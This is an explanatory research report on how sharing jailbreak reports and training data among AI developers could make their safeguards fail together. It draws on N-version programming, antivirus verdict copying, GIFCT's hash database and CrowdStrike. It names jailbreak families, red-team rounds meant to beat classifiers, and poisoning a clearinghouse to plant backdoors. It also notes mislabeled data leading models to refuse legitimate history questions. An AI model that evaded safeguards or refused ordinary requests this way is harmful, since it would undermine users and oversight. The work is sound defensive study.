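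*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the 1986 experiment in June 2026 with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200-case entry test used for the students' programs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

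One misunderstanding caused most of the shared failures. Part of the task was to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

The researchers then formed every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and let each group decide by majority vote.

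| | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting clearly helped, but the fall in the average overstates how much. One very bad version accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures, and the other 47 versions averaged about 173. Voting helped most by overruling that version. It could not help when two of the three versions had made the same mistake, and 419 is also the number of inputs on which versions in the same language failed together.

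A larger study found a smaller benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. On average, a program that passed a few basic checks solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Majority votes among three programs raised this to 90%, and among five to 91%. The gain from five programs was 44% of what it would have been if their failures were independent.

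Using different models helped most. Five programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different programming languages helped a little, and varying the instructions hardly helped, even with instructions to find an unconventional solution. Developers who use the same AI model to write variations of shared jailbreaks might therefore get similar training data even if they word their instructions differently.

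No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98%, while the best mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. Variety did not make up for lower quality here, just as adding the weak method C did not help in the probability model.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Similarly, two safeguards that fail against different jailbreaks might share a weakness, and comparing only their lists of failures would not reveal it.

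Nogueira and colleagues' results contradict the exam studies in one respect, as they found that stronger models' failures were less alike. Weak models kept making the same simple mistakes, such as using methods far too slow for large inputs, while the strongest models avoided them. The two kinds of study measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked at whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether two programs failed the same tests. The second measure is closer to joint failure, but the 12 models tested did not include the largest ones, so it is still unclear whether the best models' safeguards are becoming more or less alike.

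Almeida and colleagues measured joint failure in pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed. They compared programs written by 14 AI models with contest entries that people had written before such models existed. Pairs of AI-written programs were much more reliable than single ones, but less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent. Pairs with one human-written and one AI-written program usually did better.

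On one task, where single programs failed about once in 100,000 cases, a pair of human-written programs failed 212 times less often than a single program, an AI-written pair 119 times less often, and a mixed pair 407 times less often. On another task, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, a negative covariance that Littlewood and colleagues doubted anyone could safely assume. Figures for such reliable programs depend heavily on the few faults that remain, so the ranking of the three pairs is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Still, the result supports the advice to combine different kinds of defense, such as a trained classifier and a team of human investigators.

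### An experiment on shared attack data

A direct test would be to train several defenses on shared attack data and others on separate data, then compare how often the defenses in each group fail together. Open models and known jailbreaks would be enough for a first version.

Six open models from different developers could represent six companies. The researchers would sort jailbreaks into families, such as encoded requests, role-playing and long conversations, and keep several whole families out of training. These would represent new attacks, where identical defenses should do the most harm. The researchers would distribute the remaining jailbreaks unevenly, so that some were on several companies' lists and others on only one. Each company would then build a classifier under five conditions.

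| Condition | What each company uses |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Variations that it makes of its own jailbreaks |
| Pooled reports | Variations that it makes of everyone's jailbreaks |
| Separate samples | A different random sample of variations that one supplier makes of everyone's jailbreaks |
| One dataset | The same sample for every company |
| One fix | A single finished classifier trained on that sample |

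Every training set should contain the same number of examples, so that a better result can't be due to a larger training set. The most important comparison is between models trained on separate samples and models trained on one shared dataset, because it isolates the effect of training on identical examples.

For each condition, the researchers would report the average failure rate, any-developer failure and joint failure, separately for familiar and unfamiliar families. Attacks that defeat all six companies may be too rare to count reliably, so the researchers should also report joint failure for each of the 15 possible pairs. They would also need to test legitimate requests, to see how many each company blocks by mistake and how many all six block. Running the same attacks on the unprotected models would show which requests are easy to get answered anyway, which explained much of the overlap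 in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a useful ratio for AI systems that check one another's code: the observed rate of coincident failure divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. The ratio could mislead if researchers reported it alone. In the earlier example of two developers and a hundred attacks, pooling reports raises the ratio from 1 to 0.04 / (0.04 × 0.04), or 25, although neither developer is worse off. Ghanem also advises calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault and keeping the test cases secret, since an adversary who knows them can prepare for them.

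The test set would have to be large. If the joint failure rate were 1% with separate samples and 2% with one dataset, an ordinary statistical test would need about 2,300 independent attacks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rewordings of one trick are far from independent, so the number of attack families matters more than the number of prompts. The researchers should also repeat the procedure with several random allocations of the jailbreaks, because one unusual dataset could otherwise determine the result.

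Fixed attacks would favor the defenders, so in a final round, red teams could spend equal time on each condition and try to get past the defenses of as many of the six companies as possible. SAR would suit this round because it counts how many different attacks the teams needed.

If models trained on one shared dataset fail together about as often as models trained on separate samples, developers could share training files with little concern about making their models too alike. If the shared dataset leads to clearly more joint failures, a clearinghouse should send developers different samples instead. Pooling reports should protect developers better than working alone against familiar attack families, but it is unclear whether it would also do so against unfamiliar ones.

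The experiment couldn't show whether sharing leads developers to search less, because the researchers would decide how many jailbreaks each company finds. Only developers' records could show that, such as the number of new jailbreaks each red team found in the year before an exchange began and the year after.

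## When shared verdicts spread the same mistake: antivirus and content moderation

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI safeguards, but two older industries have shared conclusions as well as evidence for years. Antivirus companies can see which files their competitors consider malicious, and online platforms keep a common list of terrorist images and videos. In both industries, a company can save work by accepting another's verdict, but if that verdict is wrong, both make the same mistake.

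### How antivirus companies see one another's verdicts

VirusTotal is a website, launched in 2004 and now owned by Google, where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which of several dozen antivirus scanners flag it. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) explains that the person who uploads the file gets a free report and, in return, the antivirus companies get new samples of malicious software.

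The companies receive both files and verdicts. An analyst can take a file apart and run it on an isolated computer to decide whether it is harmful. A verdict shows only that a competitor's scanner flagged the file. If company A flags a file that company B's scanner let through, B can have an analyst spend an afternoon examining it or add a detection in seconds based on A's verdict.

It is sensible for antivirus vendors to look at competitors' verdicts, up to a point. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, wrote in *On the way to better testing*, on its research blog Securelist, that it and other vendors had scanned suspicious files with one another's products for years. If ten competitors identify a file as a program that downloads other malware, the analyst knows where to start.

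A copied verdict looks just like an independent confirmation. Suppose half of all uploaded files are malicious, and each company's scanner flags 90% of the malicious files and 5% of the harmless ones. A file that one scanner flags then has about a 95% chance of being malicious. If a second scanner with independent errors also flags it, the chance rises to 99.7%. But if the second company copied the first company's verdict, the chance stays at about 95%. A third company that sees both flags can't tell whether the second was copied, and if it copies them too, the next company will see three flags.

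### Kaspersky's test with harmless files

A German computer magazine showed that one antivirus vendor's false verdict could spread to others. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment in early 2010 for journalists visiting Moscow. Its staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the next few days. Within ten days, all ten of the falsely marked files were being flagged by as many as 14 other companies.

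Fourteen is the highest count, not the average. ESET, a competitor, pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files and that it had flagged none (WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010)). Kaspersky itself thought some detections came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files. Securelist gave no figures for the ten files Kaspersky had left unmarked, although these would have shown how many false alarms arise when there is nothing to copy. The test makes it very likely that some companies copied, but it doesn't show how many did.

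Kaspersky blamed the spread of false alarms on the way magazines tested antivirus products. A test might use hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers often counted a file as malicious if several scanners had flagged it. A company whose scanner correctly passed a harmless file could then lose marks for missing a threat, and regain them by copying the false alarm. Kaspersky admitted that competitors' verdicts had sometimes influenced its own detections. Panda Security, another vendor, also described the spread of false alarms between products as an industry-wide problem.

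Anyone who knows that companies copy each other's verdicts, including a criminal, can also try to plant a mistake on purpose. In 2015 Reuters reported that former Kaspersky employees accused the company of doing this to its competitors. According to the passages quoted in Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, they said that engineers put bad code into copies of common software and sent the copies anonymously to VirusTotal, so that other companies would flag the genuine software. Kaspersky denied the accusation. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared verdicts.

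### Scanners whose verdicts move together

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, looked for signs of dependence on a much larger scale. They had VirusTotal scan about 14,400 files every day for more than a year, in 2018 and 2019, and compared the verdicts of 65 scanners. They recorded each scanner's daily verdicts on each file as a string of zeros and ones, then measured how often two scanners' verdicts changed in the same direction at about the same time.

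Sixteen of the scanners fell into five tight groups. The largest had six members, including BitDefender, ESET-NOD32 and GData. On average, two scanners from that group had almost identical histories on 98% of the files. In a group of four (Microsoft's scanner, two from McAfee and one from Cyren), the average was 97%. The other 49 scanners formed no groups this tight.

Such groups can also form without copying from VirusTotal. ZoneAlarm's scanner matched Kaspersky's because it runs Kaspersky's engine, and Avast and AVG had merged in 2016. Two products that use the same engine share a defense, so a customer who installs both gets little more protection than from one.

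Zhu and colleagues also counted how often a scanner changed its verdict within a week after another scanner had made the same change. Four scanners (AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure) tended to follow many of the others, but no scanner strongly influenced all the rest. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since two companies may study the same new file separately and finish a few days apart.

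A further test shows that scanners can make the same mistake without copying each other. The researchers made files that VirusTotal had never scanned, including harmless programs with obfuscated code, which is hard to read. Malware authors use obfuscation to avoid detection, but honest companies also use it to protect their work from imitators. About three quarters of the scanners flagged at least some of the harmless obfuscated programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them.

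The scanners made these false alarms about as often on the first day, when they had no earlier verdicts to copy, as on the last. Many had probably learned to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this kind of overlap, because a harmless file that looks malicious is hard to classify correctly for all scanners that use similar methods.

Shared mistakes also make a vote among scanners less useful. When the harmless files were not obfuscated, a user could separate them well from malware by requiring between two and 15 scanners to agree. Once obfuscated harmless files were included, about 45 to 55 scanners had to agree for 95% of the flagged files to be malicious, and that threshold caught only about half of the malware.

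### What sharing achieved, and the rules of 2016

The same tests suggest that sharing samples helps companies detect malware. The researchers submitted two sets of obfuscated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The scanners detected more of it at the end of the study than on the first day. At the end, about 75% of scanners caught nearly everything in one set, but only about 25% did in the harder set. VirusTotal gives antivirus companies the files that people upload, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. The companies also have other sources, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from sharing.

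The false alarms on obfuscated programs did not improve in the same way. A missed virus eventually harms somebody who complains, but the author of a small harmless program may not know whom to contact at 20 antivirus companies. A year before it changed its rules, VirusTotal had tried to help with a project called trusted source (VirusTotal, 2015). Software makers supply the files in their catalogs, and VirusTotal notifies any antivirus company whose scanner flags one. The project can correct a false verdict at every company that copied it, but at first it covered only large software makers.

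VirusTotal changed its rules in May 2016 because security startups were using its results without contributing anything. A company that wanted to receive other scanners' verdicts had to put its own scanner on the public site. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews from security testers, as The Register (2016) reported.

Under the new rule, companies that contributed no scanner lost unlimited access to VirusTotal's verdicts but not to the files. Palo Alto Networks (2016), a security company, assured its customers that it would still receive every sample and did not rely on VirusTotal for verdicts.

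The rule addressed free-riding, which sharing centers (ISACs) also face, but did little to prevent copying. A company with a scanner on the site could still see and copy everyone else's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found the tight groups in data collected at least two years after the change. The certification requirement probably helped a little, since a new company had to show that its scanner could detect something by itself.

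### From one platform's label to another's removal

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist material. It started with four members in 2017 and had 39 at the end of 2025. Its main technical tool is a database of hashes, the digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how a label passes from one company to another:

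1. Platform A finds a video and decides that it is terrorist or violent extremist content.
2. A computes the video's hash.
3. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria for inclusion, A adds the hash to the database with labels that describe the content.
4. Someone uploads the same video to platform B, which computes its hash and finds the match.
5. B flags the video for human review, confirms the match and acts according to its own policies, for example by removing the video.

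GIFCT explains that the database holds two types of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file, so changing one pixel prevents a match. Similar-looking files have similar perceptual hashes, so a platform can recognize a video that someone has cropped or compressed.

Nobody can turn a hash back into the video, so companies can share hashes without circulating the video or handing over user data. But this also means a company that receives a hash can't check the sender's judgment until somebody uploads the same video to its platform. By contrast, an antivirus company that doubts a verdict on VirusTotal can examine the file straight away.

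The database saves a great deal of repeated work because platforms don't each have to find the same files. At the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items. More than 90,000 of the hashes relate to the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the attacker streamed live.

Small platforms may gain the most. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, gives the example of JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland. Islamic State supporters had started using it for propaganda, and he had trouble moderating posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic content, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to deal with the propaganda.

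### The content-cartel criticism

Douek, a legal scholar, nevertheless thought the database was dangerous as it existed in 2020. Douek used the term "content cartel" for an arrangement in which platforms jointly remove material or people without adequate oversight. If one platform wrongly labels an image as terrorist content, the other members become much more likely to remove it too. Without the database, the mistake might have stayed on one service.

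The person who posted the image would struggle to get the mistake corrected. Nobody outside the group knew what was in the database or which company had added an item, and no independent body audited the entries. Similar removals on several platforms could also look like separate judgments, as copied antivirus verdicts do.

An older list had already shown how much a single entry could block. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that lists child abuse images for internet providers to block, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, which also stopped most people in Britain from editing any page on Wikipedia.

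Mistakes are more likely with terrorist content than with child abuse images, because journalists, researchers and human rights groups have legitimate reasons to publish terrorist content. Douek singled out the label "glorification of terrorist acts" as notoriously vague, and it is also the most common. According to GIFCT, about 92% of the hashes had a label for the type of behavior at the end of 2025, and 76% of those labels were for glorification, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats.

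Douek still thought sharing could be useful, under proper oversight, when material is illegal and fairly easy to define and small companies can't build the tools to detect it. For legal but disputed speech, Douek thought each platform should make its own rules and defend them in public. Douek also proposed that a successful appeal on one platform should feed back into the shared database, so people wouldn't have to fight the same decision on every service.

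### GIFCT's replies, and the database in 2025 and 2026

GIFCT's main reply is that adding a hash doesn't automatically remove content anywhere else, because each company applies its own policies to a match. This is a real protection where a company has people to check matches, but Douek answered that most small platforms don't have them.

Reviewing matches before removing them could make a large difference. Suppose users upload a wrongly listed video to 20 platforms, and a reviewer who watches it notices the mistake 80% of the time. If all 20 platforms review their matches, about four of them will remove the video. If only five do and the other 15 remove every match unseen, about 16 will remove it.

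GIFCT also publishes its taxonomy, the criteria content must meet to be included in the database. The taxonomy first covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and it later added attackers' manifestos. Outsiders can use the published criteria to debate what belongs in the database, but they can't tell whether a particular entry meets them because they can't see the content behind its hash.

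GIFCT commissioned an outside human rights assessment of its procedures, published in 2021, and GIFCT (2022) reported on its progress with the recommendations. By then, GIFCT's staff had taken over managing the database from the member companies. START, a terrorism research center, later helped GIFCT draw up recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025 (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*). GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) adds the database to GIFCT's regular checks for harm.

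These reviews answer part of Douek's criticism, but they are not an audit of the entries. An auditor could take a random sample of hashes, look at the original files and report how many did not belong. GIFCT's figures for 2025 give the number of hashes and their labels, but no error rate.

Members that use GIFCT's hash database can record whether they agree with a hash's labels and its inclusion, and the contributor may remove the hash if others object. At the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, the same share that GIFCT (2025) had reported a year earlier. Nearly all of the feedback was agreement, which is mildly reassuring about those roughly 48,000 hashes, but the other 98% have no recorded second opinion. Some members also delete hashes once they no longer have the original file, a sensible precaution because they can no longer check the label.

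Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. X, a founding member as Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. Anthropic's membership gives an AI developer access to the exchange, but GIFCT does not list it among the companies that use the hash database or are preparing to. Most of those companies host what users post, while Anthropic mainly has to judge what Claude writes.

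In 2026 GIFCT planned to bring members together to discuss sharing more kinds of signal, including web addresses and the paths users take between services. Such signals may require more judgment than matching a known video, and may also put more pressure on the recipient. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* notes that European law requires platforms to give priority to reports from officially trusted organizations, such as Ireland's central bank when it reports scams. A platform that has to act quickly on a trusted report has less time to check whether it is wrong.

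### One faulty update at CrowdStrike

A defensive update can fail the same way everywhere even when no competitor copies it. CrowdStrike, an American security company with about 29,000 customers, frequently updated its software on their computers with the latest threat intelligence. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed millions of Windows machines worldwide, as The Hacker News (2024) reported.

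CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch had done no harm. The July update was the first to check that field for a specific value, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist and Windows crashed.

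CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such updates, but it passed this one because it was also wrongly built to expect 21 values from the software. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software in stages, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but it sent out threat updates after automatic checks so that customers would get them quickly.

CrowdStrike now releases threat updates in stages too. It tries each one on a small group of machines, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then either moves to larger groups or withdraws the update. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. Staged release wouldn't have corrected the mismatch, but far fewer machines would probably have crashed before somebody noticed.

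### What carries over to AI safeguards

Copying a verdict is the extreme case of sharing because the recipient makes no judgment of its own. But an AI developer that receives an attack report still tests the jailbreak on its own model, and can ignore the report if the model's answer contains nothing dangerous.

| What a company receives | What it can check before relying on it | What it takes to undo a mistake |
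|---|---|---|
| A verdict on VirusTotal | The file | Each company that copied the verdict removes its detection |
| A GIFCT hash | Nothing, until someone uploads a match | The contributor deletes the hash, and platforms restore what they removed |
| A jailbreak report | The prompt, and what its own model answers | The developer changes whatever defense it built |
| A labeled training file | Every example, if it has time to read them | The developer corrects the labels and retrains |

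A labeled training file is closer to a GIFCT hash than the table suggests, because few developers would read all of it. Suppose a clearinghouse distributes 3,000 examples, and 60 of them are ordinary questions about the history of chemical weapons that someone mislabeled as attacks. Six developers who train on the file may all start refusing such questions. If they do, comparing their refusals with one another's won't reveal the mistake, because all six will agree.

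An AI model that checks the labels might share the labeler's mistakes, just as CrowdStrike's checker shared the assumption behind the faulty update.

The magazine tests are a warning for people who design safety benchmarks. If a benchmark counted a request as harmful because most leading models refuse it, a developer whose model rightly answered the request would lose points, and the easiest way to regain them would be to copy the other models' refusals.

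These industries provide less evidence about missed attacks. Kaspersky's false verdicts and Douek's criticism both concern harmless material that companies wrongly flag, and copying a verdict of "malicious" can't by itself make a scanner miss a virus. Copying would spread a miss only if companies also trusted one another's verdicts of "harmless". AI developers could easily do that, because a classifier needs examples of acceptable requests as well as attacks. A real attack marked as acceptable would then train every recipient's classifier to let similar attacks through.

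Such a mistake would also be harder to remove than a bad hash. Deleting a hash stops all further matches with it, but a classifier trained on a wrong label may have repeated the error on thousands of requests that look nothing like the mislabeled one.

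## Ways of sharing that keep defenses different

AI developers can share a great deal about attacks without all ending up with the same defense. Seven arrangements could help, and developers already use parts of some of them. The complete arrangements, though, are mostly inferred from software engineering, probability theory and other industries, and no AI body is known to have tested whether they keep safeguards different.

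### How N-version projects keep teams apart

The most detailed rules for keeping teams apart come from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer compares the versions' results as they run. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the rules that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been developing since 1975.

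The programming teams are not allowed to contact one another. They deal only with a coordinating team, which prepares the specification, hands out test data and answers questions in writing. When a team asks about the specification, the coordinators reply either to that team alone or to every team. Replying to every team makes sense if the question exposed a mistake in the specification, because otherwise every team would build it into its program.

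Avizienis uses "fault leak" for any path by which related mistakes can get into two versions. The leak might be a casual conversation, an error in a manual that both teams use, or a faulty compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions). If two versions turn out to have related faults, the coordinators can search the stored messages for the leak and add a rule against it.

The coordinators also try to keep hints about method out of the specification, since a hint would steer every team toward the same solution. Salako and Strigini mention the worry that even a correction, if prompted by one team's question, may pass that team's view of the problem on to the others.

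For AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum or a clearinghouse could be the coordinator, and attack reports would take the place of the specification. Developers can't be completely isolated from one another, because people change employers and companies publish their research, but a coordinator can still control what goes into a report.

### Sharing attack reports but not fixes

In the simplest arrangement, a developer that discovers a jailbreak sends other developers the prompts, the names of the models the jailbreak worked on and a description of the harm it made possible. It does not share its classifier or training data. Each recipient tries the attack on its own model and designs its own defense.

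By Avizienis's reasoning, the sender should also leave out its diagnosis. If the sender explains that its classifier missed the attack because it reads one message at a time, every recipient is likely to build a classifier that reads several together. Without that explanation, one of them might have thought of limiting new accounts instead.

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, compared sharing facts with sharing solutions. They gave networks of 16 people 25 minutes to work out who was planning an imaginary terrorist attack, and its target, place and time. Participants could search for clues, send them to their contacts in the network, and see their contacts' current answers. In some networks the links formed tight clusters, so a person's contacts were also linked to one another.

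People in clusters repeated less of each other's searching, but the clustered networks produced fewer different answers. The answers that people in clusters copied were more likely to be wrong. Shore and colleagues therefore suggest that people gathering information should share it widely and keep their working theories to themselves. The clustered networks still did better overall, so in this task the better search mattered more than the lost variety.

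Sharing only reports disadvantages developers that can't turn a report into a good defense. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a skilled team needs little more than the report. But FAR.AI's tests showed that even Google had not closed gaps that other developers already knew how to close.

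The Frontier Model Forum's agreement comes closest to this arrangement, but Forum members have also exchanged safety protocols, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

### Building a fix before seeing anyone else's

Developers can exchange fixes and still keep their defenses different if each builds its own fix first. A coordinator would send the attack report to everyone on the same day and set a deadline, perhaps two weeks later. Each developer would submit a sealed fix, and the coordinator would open them all at the deadline. Developers could then add one another's fixes to their own.

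In the earlier two-developer example, each developer's failure rate falls from 24.4% to 16.8% when it runs both fixes. The two defenses are then identical, so the joint failure rate is also 16.8%. This is the same as before the exchange, because an attack still has to beat two fixes that different people designed.

The main drawback is that developers do the same engineering twice. Running more fixes also causes more needless refusals. If each fix wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, two together may block almost 2%. The arrangement fails if a developer submits a token fix to see everyone else's, so the coordinator would have to test each submission against the reported attack before releasing the others.

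No AI body is known to do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose part of what it would require, a clearinghouse that notifies all affected developers at the same time and gives them a limited period to fix a jailbreak before anyone publishes it. The period is meant to protect the public while developers work, but it would also give each developer time to think independently.

### When less communication helps a group

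Delaying the exchange of fixes is a mild form of the more general idea that a group may learn more if its members know less about one another's results. Zollman (2007) found this effect in a computer simulation of scientists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then learns from their own results and those of the doctors they are in touch with.

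If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run with the new drug can lead them all to drop it. Nobody then collects more data on it, so they never discover their mistake. If the doctors form a ring, in which each hears from only two others, the misleading results spread more slowly. Some doctors keep prescribing the new drug, and their results may lead the others to return to it. Zollman found that sparser networks were more likely to settle on the better drug but took longer.

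Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated people who copy more successful colleagues. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run. In *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation*, teams in an online data science competition did better on a complex problem when their networks spread information less efficiently, though earlier experiments had given mixed results.

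The disagreement has to end eventually. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can keep a group exploring long enough to find the truth, but that a group with both may never settle on it.

AI developers could make the doctors' mistake with defenses. Suppose one developer compares activity across accounts for a month and catches nobody. If the other five hear about it, they may all drop the method, even though there may have been little misuse to catch that month.

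Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulation with a wider range of settings and found that less communication helped only when learning was hard, meaning that the group was small, each round produced little data, and the two drugs were almost equally good. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

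The delay can also be very long. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, a fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

Six developers are a small group, so one of the three conditions holds, but the other two often won't. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's first test, for instance, the guard classifier did so much better than the other safeguards that developers would notice this even without restricting communication.

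Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies than ignoring good data, such as having some researchers keep testing the less popular option or having everyone demand more evidence before settling. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* likewise treats slower communication as only one of many ways to keep a group's solutions varied for a while. In models cited by Rosenstock and colleagues, more communication is better when some members push their own view regardless of the evidence, which is relevant if a company has a safety product to sell.

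These models therefore give a weak reason to withhold attack reports and a somewhat better one to wait before telling competitors that a new kind of defense doesn't work.

### Different training data for different developers

A clearinghouse that supplies training examples could send each developer a different selection and keep some back for testing. Suppose it has 10,000 variations of known jailbreaks. It holds back 2,000 and sends each of six developers a random 4,000 of the remaining 8,000. Any two developers then share about 2,000 examples, and only about 125 of the 8,000 go to no developer.

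Salako and Strigini's theorem on common influences implies that separate draws from the same source can't increase expected joint failure if nothing else changes. Any reduction depends on how many of a fix's failures come from gaps in the data. In the two-developer example, suppose that training both fixes on one file makes them fail together on 5% of attacks, half of each fix's failures. Joint failure is then 20.4%, compared with 16.8% if the fixes fail independently. Partly overlapping files would probably give a figure in between.

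Bishop's model of fault removal suggests that the developers don't all have to depart from the shared material. If one developer removes weaknesses in a common order and the other in a random order, the proportion of weaknesses they share falls by as much as if both had used random orders. So a single company working from its own data would become less like all the others.

Bishop also estimated the effect of a smaller overlap, assuming that weaknesses the developers have in common are no more serious than the rest. If two developers each fail against 1% of attacks and have 20% of their weaknesses in common, both fail against about 0.21% of attacks. With 10% in common, both fail against about 0.11%. When failures are this rare, nearly all joint failures come from the common weaknesses.

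The drawback is that each developer has less to learn from. If the smaller file raised the failure rate of each fix from 10% to 12%, each developer would fail against 26.1% of attacks instead of 24.4%. That matters for real jailbreaks, which are scarce, but an AI model can produce variations in almost any quantity, so the clearinghouse could give every developer its own full-sized file of them. The clearinghouse should also hold back only variations for testing, because no developer will have learned to stop a real attack that was held back.

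Random selection doesn't protect against a bad batch. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger phrase) in models of very different sizes. An attacker could try the same thing by sending false reports to a clearinghouse, though the number needed could be quite different for a small file of safety examples. If 500 of the 8,000 examples were malicious, each developer would get about 250 of them. Dividing the examples by contributor would limit the damage because only some developers would receive the bad batch, and their classifiers would then disagree with the others.

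No AI body is known to divide training data in this way.

### Assigning different methods

Under forced diversity, a coordinator asks developers to defend against the same attack by different methods. Avizienis lists what an N-version project can vary: the people and their training, the algorithms, the development methods, the programming languages, the tools and the tests. AI developers could similarly use different people to label examples, different AI models to write variations, and different kinds of safeguard.

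In the earlier example, pairing a developer that examines each conversation (method A) with one that compares activity across accounts (method B) cut the chance of both failing from 13% to 5%. But it raised the chance of at least one failing from 47% to 55%, which helps an attacker who can use either model.

It is better for both developers to use both methods if they can. If each uses a different method and the methods fail independently, each developer fails against 5% of attacks, both fail against 0.25%, and at least one fails against just under 10%. Assigning methods therefore makes sense mainly when each developer has the time or skill for only one.

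The arrangement can fail if a company is assigned a method it is bad at, or if two methods depend on the same part. For example, a conversation classifier and an account monitor could share a blind spot if both companies used the same AI model to write their test attacks. Companies are also unlikely to let a body of competitors choose their defenses. They might accept a confidential register of the methods each one uses, which would at least show when all six relied on the same kind of classifier.

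OpenAI trains some of its defense layers separately so that they fail on different attacks. No organization is known to coordinate defense methods among companies.

### Paying for independent search

Different fixes can't stop an attack that nobody has found. In the two-developer example, 16 of the 16.8 percentage points of joint failure come from attacks that neither developer discovered. If each raised its chance of finding an attack from 0.6 to 0.7, joint failure would fall to 9.9%.

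Because sharing can reduce developers' incentive to search for attacks themselves, an exchange could require members to keep searching. Each developer would keep funding its own red team and, each year, would either share a set number of new attacks with the others or pay into a common bounty fund. VirusTotal introduced a similar requirement for antivirus companies in 2016.

A red team could pad its quota by rewording one jailbreak 50 times. To prevent this, the exchange could count a report only if the attack works on another member's model and that member didn't already know about it. Before reading the others' reports, each developer would have to deposit a sealed, dated list of the attacks it already knew. Those lists would also provide the independent samples needed for capture-recapture. Small companies should have smaller quotas than large ones, or they probably won't join.

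Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the developers jointly fund bounties for outside researchers. This would also help discoveries reach other companies, which the rules of existing programs can prevent. Researchers who report weapons-related jailbreaks to OpenAI or Anthropic have to sign confidentiality agreements, which don't clearly allow them to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks does allow this, but doesn't pay researchers.

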